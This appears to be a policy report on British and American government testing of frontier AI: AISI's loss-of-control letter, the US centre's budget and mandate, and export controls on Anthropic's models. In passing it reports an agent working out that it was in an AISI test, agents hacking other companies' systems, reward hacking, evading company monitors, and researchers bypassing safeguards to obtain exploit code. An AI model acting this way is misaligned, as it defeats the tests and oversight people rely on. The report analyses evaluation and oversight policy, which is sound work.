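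Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In April AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Rare behaviour

The behaviour that matters most may also be too rare for a test to catch. If a model did something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks, a company that ran a million tasks a year would see about 100 cases. A test of 122 runs, the number AISI made in July, would miss the behaviour almost 99 per cent of the time. AISI would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $5 million for one model in one setting.

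Some behaviour also takes time to appear. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, emerged only after staff had begun using it, and that long, networked tasks were hard to test in a short period. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws on Anthropic's documents and concludes that the main effort should move from testing before release towards staged release and live monitoring. AISI reportedly had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, and this change would require it to see what happens inside companies over months.

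### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors put their concerns to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a four-page letter dated 29 November. The next day he read out two passages to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the House of Commons select committees (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). His office published the letter that afternoon.

In those passages, de Zoete and Burnikell state as fact that AI is advancing rapidly and that companies are using it to build their next models. They add that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The numbers from AISI's research in Woollacott's *AI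 could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) are the institute's estimates of how fast cyber ability is growing.

The directors say it is "highly uncertain" how far AI will take over AI development, including whether it could build more capable systems with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They attach the same uncertainty to their own conclusion that, on the current course, AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, with potentially significant consequences for harm.

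None of these passages gives a likelihood or a date. "Could" is compatible with a probability of 1 per cent or 70 per cent, and "significant" harm might mean anything from a bad year for hospitals to the end of civilisation. The conclusion therefore expresses uncertainty but contains no other element of a risk estimate. AISI's directors could have given a rough likelihood by borrowing the scale the NCSC uses for its judgements about AI.

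They may have had good reason not to. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, explains that AI agents now write code and run experiments for the companies, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. It gives reasons why progress might slow as well as speed up, and warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure models and assess their risks. In that case, AISI would have less time to make an estimate just when ministers most needed one.

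### A number with its evidence removed

METR had recently tried to quantify one of the trends in the letter. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty".

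This is the kind of figure a loss-of-control model needs, because the pace of progress determines how much time people have to improve oversight. But Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. Even the narrow redactions that Anthropic's terms with METR allow can leave readers unable to check the main result.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, raised Anthropic's redactions with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the hearing. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading companies himself, including Anthropic, and that some people in that world thought intervention was necessary. He said his own intervention had come from those conversations, from AISI and from talks with other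 leaders. Burnham was therefore relying partly on what the companies chose to tell him.

### The prime minister's response

Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the principles as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. At the hearing, Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. He hopes to conclude the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for purposes that include testing advanced models, cyber defence, and protecting schools,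 hospitals and councils.

Much of the urgency came from a different danger, the misuse of AI. On Friday 27 November attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and Burnham told the committee that they had used AI tools. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. That is a striking increase, although some of it might reflect better detection. As far as anyone has reported, the attackers had full control of their tools, so these attacks do little to show whether humans will lose control of AI.

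The warning also became stronger as others repeated it. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed to AISI's letter the statement that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The official transcript shows that Burnham added those words himself after he finished reading the passage. AISI's directors had written that it was highly uncertain whether recursive self-improvement would happen at all. By the time his office issued its statement, Burnham was saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

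Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, which supported an announcement he wanted to make. Its publication therefore doesn't show whether AISI could publish a warning that the prime minister found inconvenient.

### Would a number have served ministers better?

Burnham had already faced questions in the Commons in September, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, that would be at least 1 per cent a year. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security". Later that month Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

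AISI is the government's own adviser, and its letter arrived two days after the attack on a large department. Burnham had also promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. Hubinger's figure has a severity and a period, which AISI's conclusion lacks, but it was one company employee's opinion, and a minister could not have defended a policy by citing it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that AISI's words persuaded Burnham where Hubinger's number had not.

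The case for AISI's wording is that its directors had little to base a probability on. The team recruited to build the risk models had published nothing under its own name, the propensity tests did not transfer to real use, and much of the remaining evidence belonged to the companies. Critics could have called any figure falsely precise, and a low one might have reassured people without good reason. Burnham also didn't need a probability to set up a committee and start talks with other countries, just as the NCSC hadn't needed one to advise organisations on security.

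Ministers have harder decisions ahead. An international agreement might ask companies to slow down or governments to give up economic growth, and other leaders will want to know how large a risk would justify that. Ministers also have to divide money between protecting hospitals from criminals and learning how to supervise advanced AI, and the word "could" does not help them decide how. A second letter in the same terms would not show them whether the danger had grown or shrunk. For these purposes, even a range as wide as 0.1 to 10 per cent over ten years for a defined disaster would be better than the November wording, provided that AISI explained who had made the estimate and why they disagreed.

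AISI could begin with forecasts it can soon check. It could ask a panel of experts how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, a developer will train a leading model without people choosing the experiments, or that a model in AISI's tests will get past a company's monitor more than half the time. Neither event would be a catastrophe, but ministers would learn within about a year whether the panel's judgement was any good, and could then decide how much weight to give its estimate of catastrophic risk.

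## The US centre: budget, staff and legal basis

American companies develop most of the world's leading AI models, but their government spends far less on testing them than the British government does. The US centre gets $10 million a year from Congress and has perhaps 20 to 30 staff. No statute defines its work, and in early November it still had no permanent director. Members of both parties want to strengthen it, although none of their three main bills would give it the power to demand evidence from developers.

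### Three budget figures

Reports put the centre's budget at $10 million, $15 million or $55 million. In a budget statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the centre for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. In the same statement, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on all its AI research and measurement. That sum includes the centre's $10 million, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations explained in a letter to Congress.

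To reach the $15 million figure, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, counts half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The centre could spend the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, a period that is now over. The government approved the loan mainly for building evaluation tools and testing models and safeguards, a narrower purpose than the centre's present work. In June Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed an amendment on repaying loans, but withdrew it.

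Congress had also given the centre $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The total was $30 million over three years, during which AI models became far more capable and more expensive to test.

AISI's £66 million is roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is almost six times the American budget with the loan and almost nine times the budget without it. Published comparisons differ mostly because of whether they count the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* uses the larger American budget, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) uses $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of AISI's.

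President Trump asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, including $16 million for faster testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. His officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### What the money buys

The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year in salary ($195,200) and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for compute or contractors. That is consistent with the best public staff figure, which is 20 to 30 full-time employees and comes from the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. AISI has more than 100 people in technical roles alone. The figure for the US centre may now be too high, since ABC News reported in November that people had left.

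Low pay doesn't explain the difference in size between the US centre and AISI. The $195,200 salary is the top of the main federal pay scale, and AISI's usual maximum of £145,000 is worth about the same. Both are far below the median of more than $500,000 that the America First Policy Institute gives for software engineers at AI companies. The US centre does face extra obstacles to hiring. It hires only American citizens, and the America First Policy Institute says most employees of AI developers are foreign nationals. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

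NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams at the centre: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. The centre has few staff, an average of three to five per team, and no team was hiring at the end of September. No team's name or list of main activities includes loss of control or risk modelling, whereas AISI advertised for a team to model the risks of AI agents.

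A team of six to estimate catastrophic risk would cost the US centre about $2.1 million at the Institute for Progress's rate, which is a fifth of the centre's appropriation. The same sum would be less than 3 per cent of AISI's budget. The US centre's director would probably have to cut a substantial part of its existing testing to pay for the team.

More money would remove that choice. The Institute for Progress estimates that a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and one able to carry out all its current tasks would need $84 million. Even the larger budget would leave little for measuring rare behaviour. It includes about $5.7 million for compute, or 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs. One $5 million search for behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would use most of that, unless the developer supplied the compute free.

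### The meaning of "demonstrable"

The centre's mandate comes from a June 2025 announcement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and he or a successor could change it without asking Congress. The mandate focuses on "demonstrable risks", and it is debatable whether loss of control is one of them.

It makes more sense to read "demonstrable" as covering any risk if a test can demonstrate an important part of it, such as a model's ability to design a pathogen or break out of a sealed computer. Limiting the word to harms that have already happened would exclude a catastrophic loss of control, but it would also exclude an epidemic started with AI's help, and biosecurity is one of Lutnick's own examples. Under the broader reading, the centre could test for the abilities and behaviour that might lead to a loss of control.

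This became easier to argue in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Representative Jay Obernolte, the centre's main supporter in Congress, called the hack a "loss of control" and said it underlined the urgency of the centre's mission. The centre already does some related work. Its agent security team studies reward hacking, a form of cheating, and its frontier assessment team considers how models' abilities may change.

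The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre 17 tasks. The America First Policy Institute's summary of them includes work with other agencies on controlling AI systems, but no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The plan's recommendations are not legally binding, so a director could add such an estimate. However, the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March included spreading AI through the American economy and helping American products succeed abroad. Publishing a high probability of catastrophe could make both harder, and officials who wanted to avoid the subject could argue that the risk was not "demonstrable".

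### Agreements with developers

The centre's agreements with leading developers give it privileged access to models before and after release. Its staff share their results with the companies in confidence to help them improve their safeguards. The companies' terms of service forbid users from trying to defeat those safeguards, so the centre's testers need permission to do so, which the companies give by waiving the terms.

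Public information about which companies have signed agreements is incomplete. The America First Policy Institute names OpenAI and xAI among them. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. The agreements may still be in force, but the removal made it harder for outsiders to know which models the centre could test.

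The centre has separate arrangements with outside specialists, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, which give it access to private tests and to data on how AI is spreading. These arrangements could supply some of the expert judgement that a risk model needs, but they can't replace developers' records of misuse and internal use.

Companies have practical reasons to cooperate with the centre, as they do with AISI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it sees some benefit in government testing. But a company may like having an expert tester help it fix faults and still object if the tester publishes an estimate of the chance that its product will cause a disaster.

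### Help from the Energy Department and intelligence agencies

The centre can partly make up for its small size by working with other parts of the government. It leads a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose other members in March were the Energy, Homeland Security and Defense departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health.

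The Energy Department runs laboratories that study nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. Their specialists could help judge whether a model's answer about a weapon would work and which of the remaining steps would stop an amateur. The intelligence agencies could help estimate how many attackers and attempts there might be. With both kinds of evidence, the American government could fill in more of a misuse estimate than you would expect from a budget of $10 million.

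The taskforce does not seem to have that aim, however. Its stated goals are to coordinate testing, use its members' expertise in evaluations and pass findings to the national security agencies. An estimate would also require those agencies to share what they know about attackers with the people modelling the risk. The centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so another agency might have to combine the secret and public evidence, and might keep the estimate secret.

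A shortage of secure computers makes classified testing harder. Officials can't safely send secret details about a weapon to a company's ordinary servers, so they need a copy of the model on a machine approved for classified work. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East and acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips for classified use in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing capacity on classified networks. Commercial data centres built that year had tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips.

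The centre also needs enough staff to make use of its partners. The America First Policy Institute reports that the centre already struggles to handle requests from other agencies, including the intelligence agencies.

### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him that month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026).

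Arvind Raman became the centre's acting director three weeks after taking charge of NIST, which he still runs. The centre's appropriation is about half of 1 per cent of NIST's budget. The Commerce Department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November, nearly 16 weeks later.

The effect of the leadership changes on staffing is hard to measure, because ABC News doesn't say how many people left or how many of them left because of the changes. The lack of vacancies in September could be due to a tight budget, a decision to wait for a new director or something else. By November the centre had also stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office, so people may have had several reasons to leave. Two former officials would discuss the new arrangement only anonymously, to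 protect current staff from repercussions.

Transformer found that the centre was still testing frontier models and doing research in the summer, and that its staff included Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But Burns's removal may discourage others at the leading companies from joining. A new risk-modelling team would also need a director willing to defend its work for several years.

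### Three bills

Congress has considered three main proposals to write the centre into law. The most advanced is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved 29–0 on 25 June. The table uses the substitute text that Obernolte offered in committee.

| Bill | Where the centre would be | Rules on companies' information | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST | Officials need the company's consent to publish it, and no American government body may use it to regulate the company | Approved by House committee, June 2026 |
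| Great American AI Act | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Staff could analyse reports by licensed auditors, as well as public or volunteered information | Discussion draft, June 2026; not yet introduced that summer |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | NIST | Only the company and the centre may see confidential material; staff may share anonymised totals | Introduced in the Senate, 2026 |

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee vote as the last action on the bill. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, members will have to reintroduce it.

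The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year, double the present appropriation, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte withdrew an amendment to authorise $100 million, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer also attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stopped the House Science Committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, supported the larger figure, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, later told the Science Committee that the centre could use more resources.

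The bill would also help with other obstacles. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the centre could run classified evaluations by agreement with developers, and its director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts for the centre outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. An annual report to Congress would have to cover dangerous abilities that AI systems might plausibly gain in the coming years. According to its record of the meeting, the committee also adopted an amendment on trends in autonomous AI research. This amendment would give staff a clear legal basis for studying one possible route to loss of control.

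The consent rule is a serious weakness because it might force the centre to choose between using the best evidence and being free to publish. Suppose a company let the centre study its misuse logs, and staff used them to estimate a 2 per cent yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack that killed 1,000 people. The director could generally publish the centre's assessments, but the company could argue that publishing this estimate would reveal confidential information and refuse consent.

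The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) comes much closer to setting up a risk estimate. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property losses. The causes it covers include help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model "evading control". This definition sets the severity and makes clear that loss of control counts, but it does not specify a time period or how probable a "material" risk must be.

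Developers would need licensed private auditors to assess whether their precautions kept the risk acceptable. The draft treats a risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage has an expected cost of $100 million, and a successful product's benefits could easily exceed that. This test would make auditors consider probabilities, but they might still approve a model that many people would consider too dangerous. The centre would license the auditors and analyse their reports, so it could compare their judgements without making the original estimates itself.

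The draft would authorise $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It has little support, mainly because it would override many state AI laws. Transformer judged in the summer that this left it almost no chance of passing in the present Congress.

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (Young and Cantwell, 2026) would give the centre the more modest mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary methods for assessing AI. The bill would create no new enforcement power, but it would set up a programme with the Energy Department's laboratories to test for dangers including autonomous cyberattacks and biological weapons, using classified facilities where necessary. Its confidentiality rule could prevent the centre from showing a company's detailed misuse records to intelligence analysts. They might receive only anonymised totals, which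 would make it difficult to match a suspicious account to a known group.

### NIST or somewhere else

Supporters of keeping the centre in NIST point to the agency's long record of impartial measurement. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories argue that NIST's work on test methods and standards has earned trust across many industries. As with AISI, companies may speak more freely to a body that can't punish them. The AI Security and Innovation Act would apply NIST's procedures for reviewing publications to the centre's reports as far as practicable. These are advantages for an office that has to persuade companies and the public that its tests are fair.

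One argument for moving the centre out of the Commerce Department is that the department's purpose is to promote economic growth, so its officials may not welcome an estimate that would delay an important American product. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to Transformer. The Energy Department is probably the strongest candidate for work on weapons because it has expertise in national security and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

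Moving the centre out of NIST but keeping it in Commerce, as Obernolte and Trahan propose, might give its director more authority but would not remove the conflict with the department's purpose. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study a transfer within the department. A move to the Department of Energy would take the centre out of Commerce, but more of its work would probably be secret. Wherever the centre was, developers would still decide whether to share their usage records unless Congress required them to.

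## US decisions on frontier models in 2026 and the use made of government tests

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and two White House offices got OpenAI to hold back one of its own. The US centre seems to have tested all three models, but other officials made the decisions. The administration had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of new models, so the main public account of its findings comes from one of the companies whose models it tested.

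### The June order

President Trump rejected a draft executive order on advanced AI hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly because David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser until March, objected. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The two texts are much the same, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by a Washington lobbying firm. The main change was that officials could spend up to 30 days with a new model, rather than 90, before its developer shared it with anyone else. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

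The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of testing. They had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The three bodies must consult several people, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the head of NIST. The order does not mention the US centre. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

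Companies can choose whether to take part. A company that does would give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks, which the company and the government would select together. The order states that it does not create a compulsory licence for new models.

This arrangement improves on developers' own thresholds in that the government decides where the line is. But the tests cover only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control, and they sort models into two groups without estimating how likely an attack is. The threshold is also secret. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes.

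The NSA at least has its own hackers and intelligence about foreign ones, which an estimate of cyber risk would need. CISA and the Treasury look weaker. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. It adds that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little expertise in AI risks generally.

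### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

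The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

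Lutnick formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Lutnick apparently had less influence than some of them. The centre was "only peripherally involved". Its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. Fall did not meet Anthropic and administration officials for technical talks until the Monday after the White House first responded.

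The department used its power over exports, which was a new way to control an AI model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that officials had advised since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. One of the rules Lutnick cited lets officials require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. According to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), the letter raised this concern about countries such as China and Russia.

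The department therefore had to judge the risk, but it did not explain how it did so. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The classified tests that Trump had ordered ten days earlier were not due for another seven weeks.

### What the tests could and could not settle

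Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent a combined thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. This is compatible with the Amazon report, because a model can resist every universal jailbreak anyone tries and still have many narrow weaknesses. Anthropic said at the launch that people would probably find some narrow weaknesses.

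The officials therefore had to decide how much danger a narrow weakness posed. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, Anthropic reported that it gave eight other models the exploitation task from the Amazon report and that all eight produced the same demonstration. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic's report is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and taking Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people did little to stop them. The withdrawal also deprived defenders of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

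Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and its comparison covered only the behaviour in the report. Officials may have feared that a foreign intelligence service could widen a small gap, or they may have had evidence they could not share. The centre's staff were well placed to repeat the comparison, try to widen the gap themselves and advise on how much the bypass would help a skilled attacker. Nobody has reported that officials asked for this work before they acted. Even a rough estimate of the extra risk would have been more useful to Lutnick than a finding that no universal jailbreak was known.

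On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, or automated filter, and said that it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Techopedia reported that the centre had verified the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic did not claim this in its statement.

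The centre's view may have carried more weight at this stage, since Tom's Hardware reports that the centre reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended. But if it found the old safeguards extraordinarily strong as well, its findings were as much a reason not to impose the controls as to lift them. Bessent and Wiles had meanwhile pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Without the centre's report, it is impossible to tell whether its tests changed anyone's mind or gave officials a respectable reason for a decision they already wanted.

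Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. It will notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. These notices could supply some of the evidence about misuse that only developers hold, though Anthropic will decide which patterns are significant. The compute is valuable to a centre with a budget of $10 million, but it would make the testers more reliant on a company they assess.

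### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its next model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. The offices were the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios. Axios said this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

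OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that the preview had 20 partners and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". The public launch followed on 9 July.

In this case the centre did the testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. A White House official denied that there had been any approval, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how to release their models. This is consistent with the June order. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products overnight, and said that a staggered launch was not its preferred way to release a model. A company in that position could feel that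 it had little choice, even though it was legally free to refuse.

The table sets out what is publicly known about each decision.

| Date (2026) | Decision | Who made it | Part played by the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign nationals to use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Lutnick, after a struggle among senior officials | Seems to have tested the model days earlier |
| By 25 June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Offices of Cairncross and Kratsios | None reported |
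| 26 June | Mythos 5 exempted for trusted partners | Lutnick | Its director had held technical talks with Anthropic |
| 30 June | Controls on both models lifted | Lutnick | Had tested the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic |
| 7 July | "Green light" for GPT-5.6 | Not named; the White House denies giving one | Had carried out further tests |

None of these entries includes a published finding by the centre. Transformer also noted that the documents the companies released with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the centre. This may be weak evidence about the quality of the centre's tests, since it gives developers its results in confidence.

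### The testing framework

The administration finalized the voluntary tests on time. A White House official announced this on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss the tests.

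The administration had still not published the framework in September, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists was still calling for public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so at least that part of the framework had probably not been published by then. In September the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, which suggests that some kind of testing was under way.

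The government could keep the test questions secret and still be open about the tests' purpose and method, as Canada's institute has proposed. It could publish the kinds of ability it tests, the rule for designating a model, and the number of models that have met that rule. Outsiders could then at least judge whether the framework measures something relevant to a catastrophe.

The GPT-5.6 episode also exposed a gap in the order. The 30 days cover the period before trusted partners receive a model, but OpenAI's wait came between the partners' access and the public launch, and the order sets no limit on that period. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if the government still has concerns when the 30 days end. In theory the developer can go ahead, but the Brennan Center points out that the controls on Fable 5 gave developers reason to doubt that they can.

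### The halt to publication

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models. Five weeks earlier, when the centre expanded its agreements with developers, Fall had said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

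The pause was to last while the administration implemented the June order, and came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The centre could still test models and share its findings within the government.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role and accepted that leading models raised serious security questions, but asked them to let the centre continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports had shown American businesses the weaknesses of Chinese models.

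In August Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

Security is a plausible reason for withholding some results, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help a criminal choose a tool or copy a technique. It is a weaker reason for withholding all of them, since AISI published its success rates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring while keeping its most dangerous findings private.

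The official explanation also implied an end date. The framework was ready by 3 August, but the centre had not resumed publication by 8 November. Officials might reply that carrying out the order involves much more than writing the tests. Even so, the pause had lasted five months with no announced limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released several new models in that time.

### Reporting to the White House

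On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. It cited two unnamed former officials and did not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said that the public was best served by nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. An informal arrangement makes the danger worse because it leaves no written rule about who may change a report. If the centre estimated that a new model carried a 3 per cent yearly risk of a major attack, and officials changed this to "low" before publication, nobody outside would know.

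Others thought the arrangement could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In June the centre ran the tests but had little say in what followed, which gives this argument some weight. An adviser with direct access to the White House can explain a result before officials decide, correct misunderstandings and ask what they need to know next. AISI has also moved closer to the core of the British government, and its warning reached the prime minister within a day.

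But influence over a private decision does not give the public an estimate it can trust. When the centre could publish its findings, officials who ignored them risked embarrassment. Now that it can't, its influence depends on officials wanting its advice. The extra money was also only a possibility in November.

The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council could use the centre's evidence in an overall assessment, which might be the closest yet to an official American estimate. However, the White House did not indicate that the report would contain probabilities.

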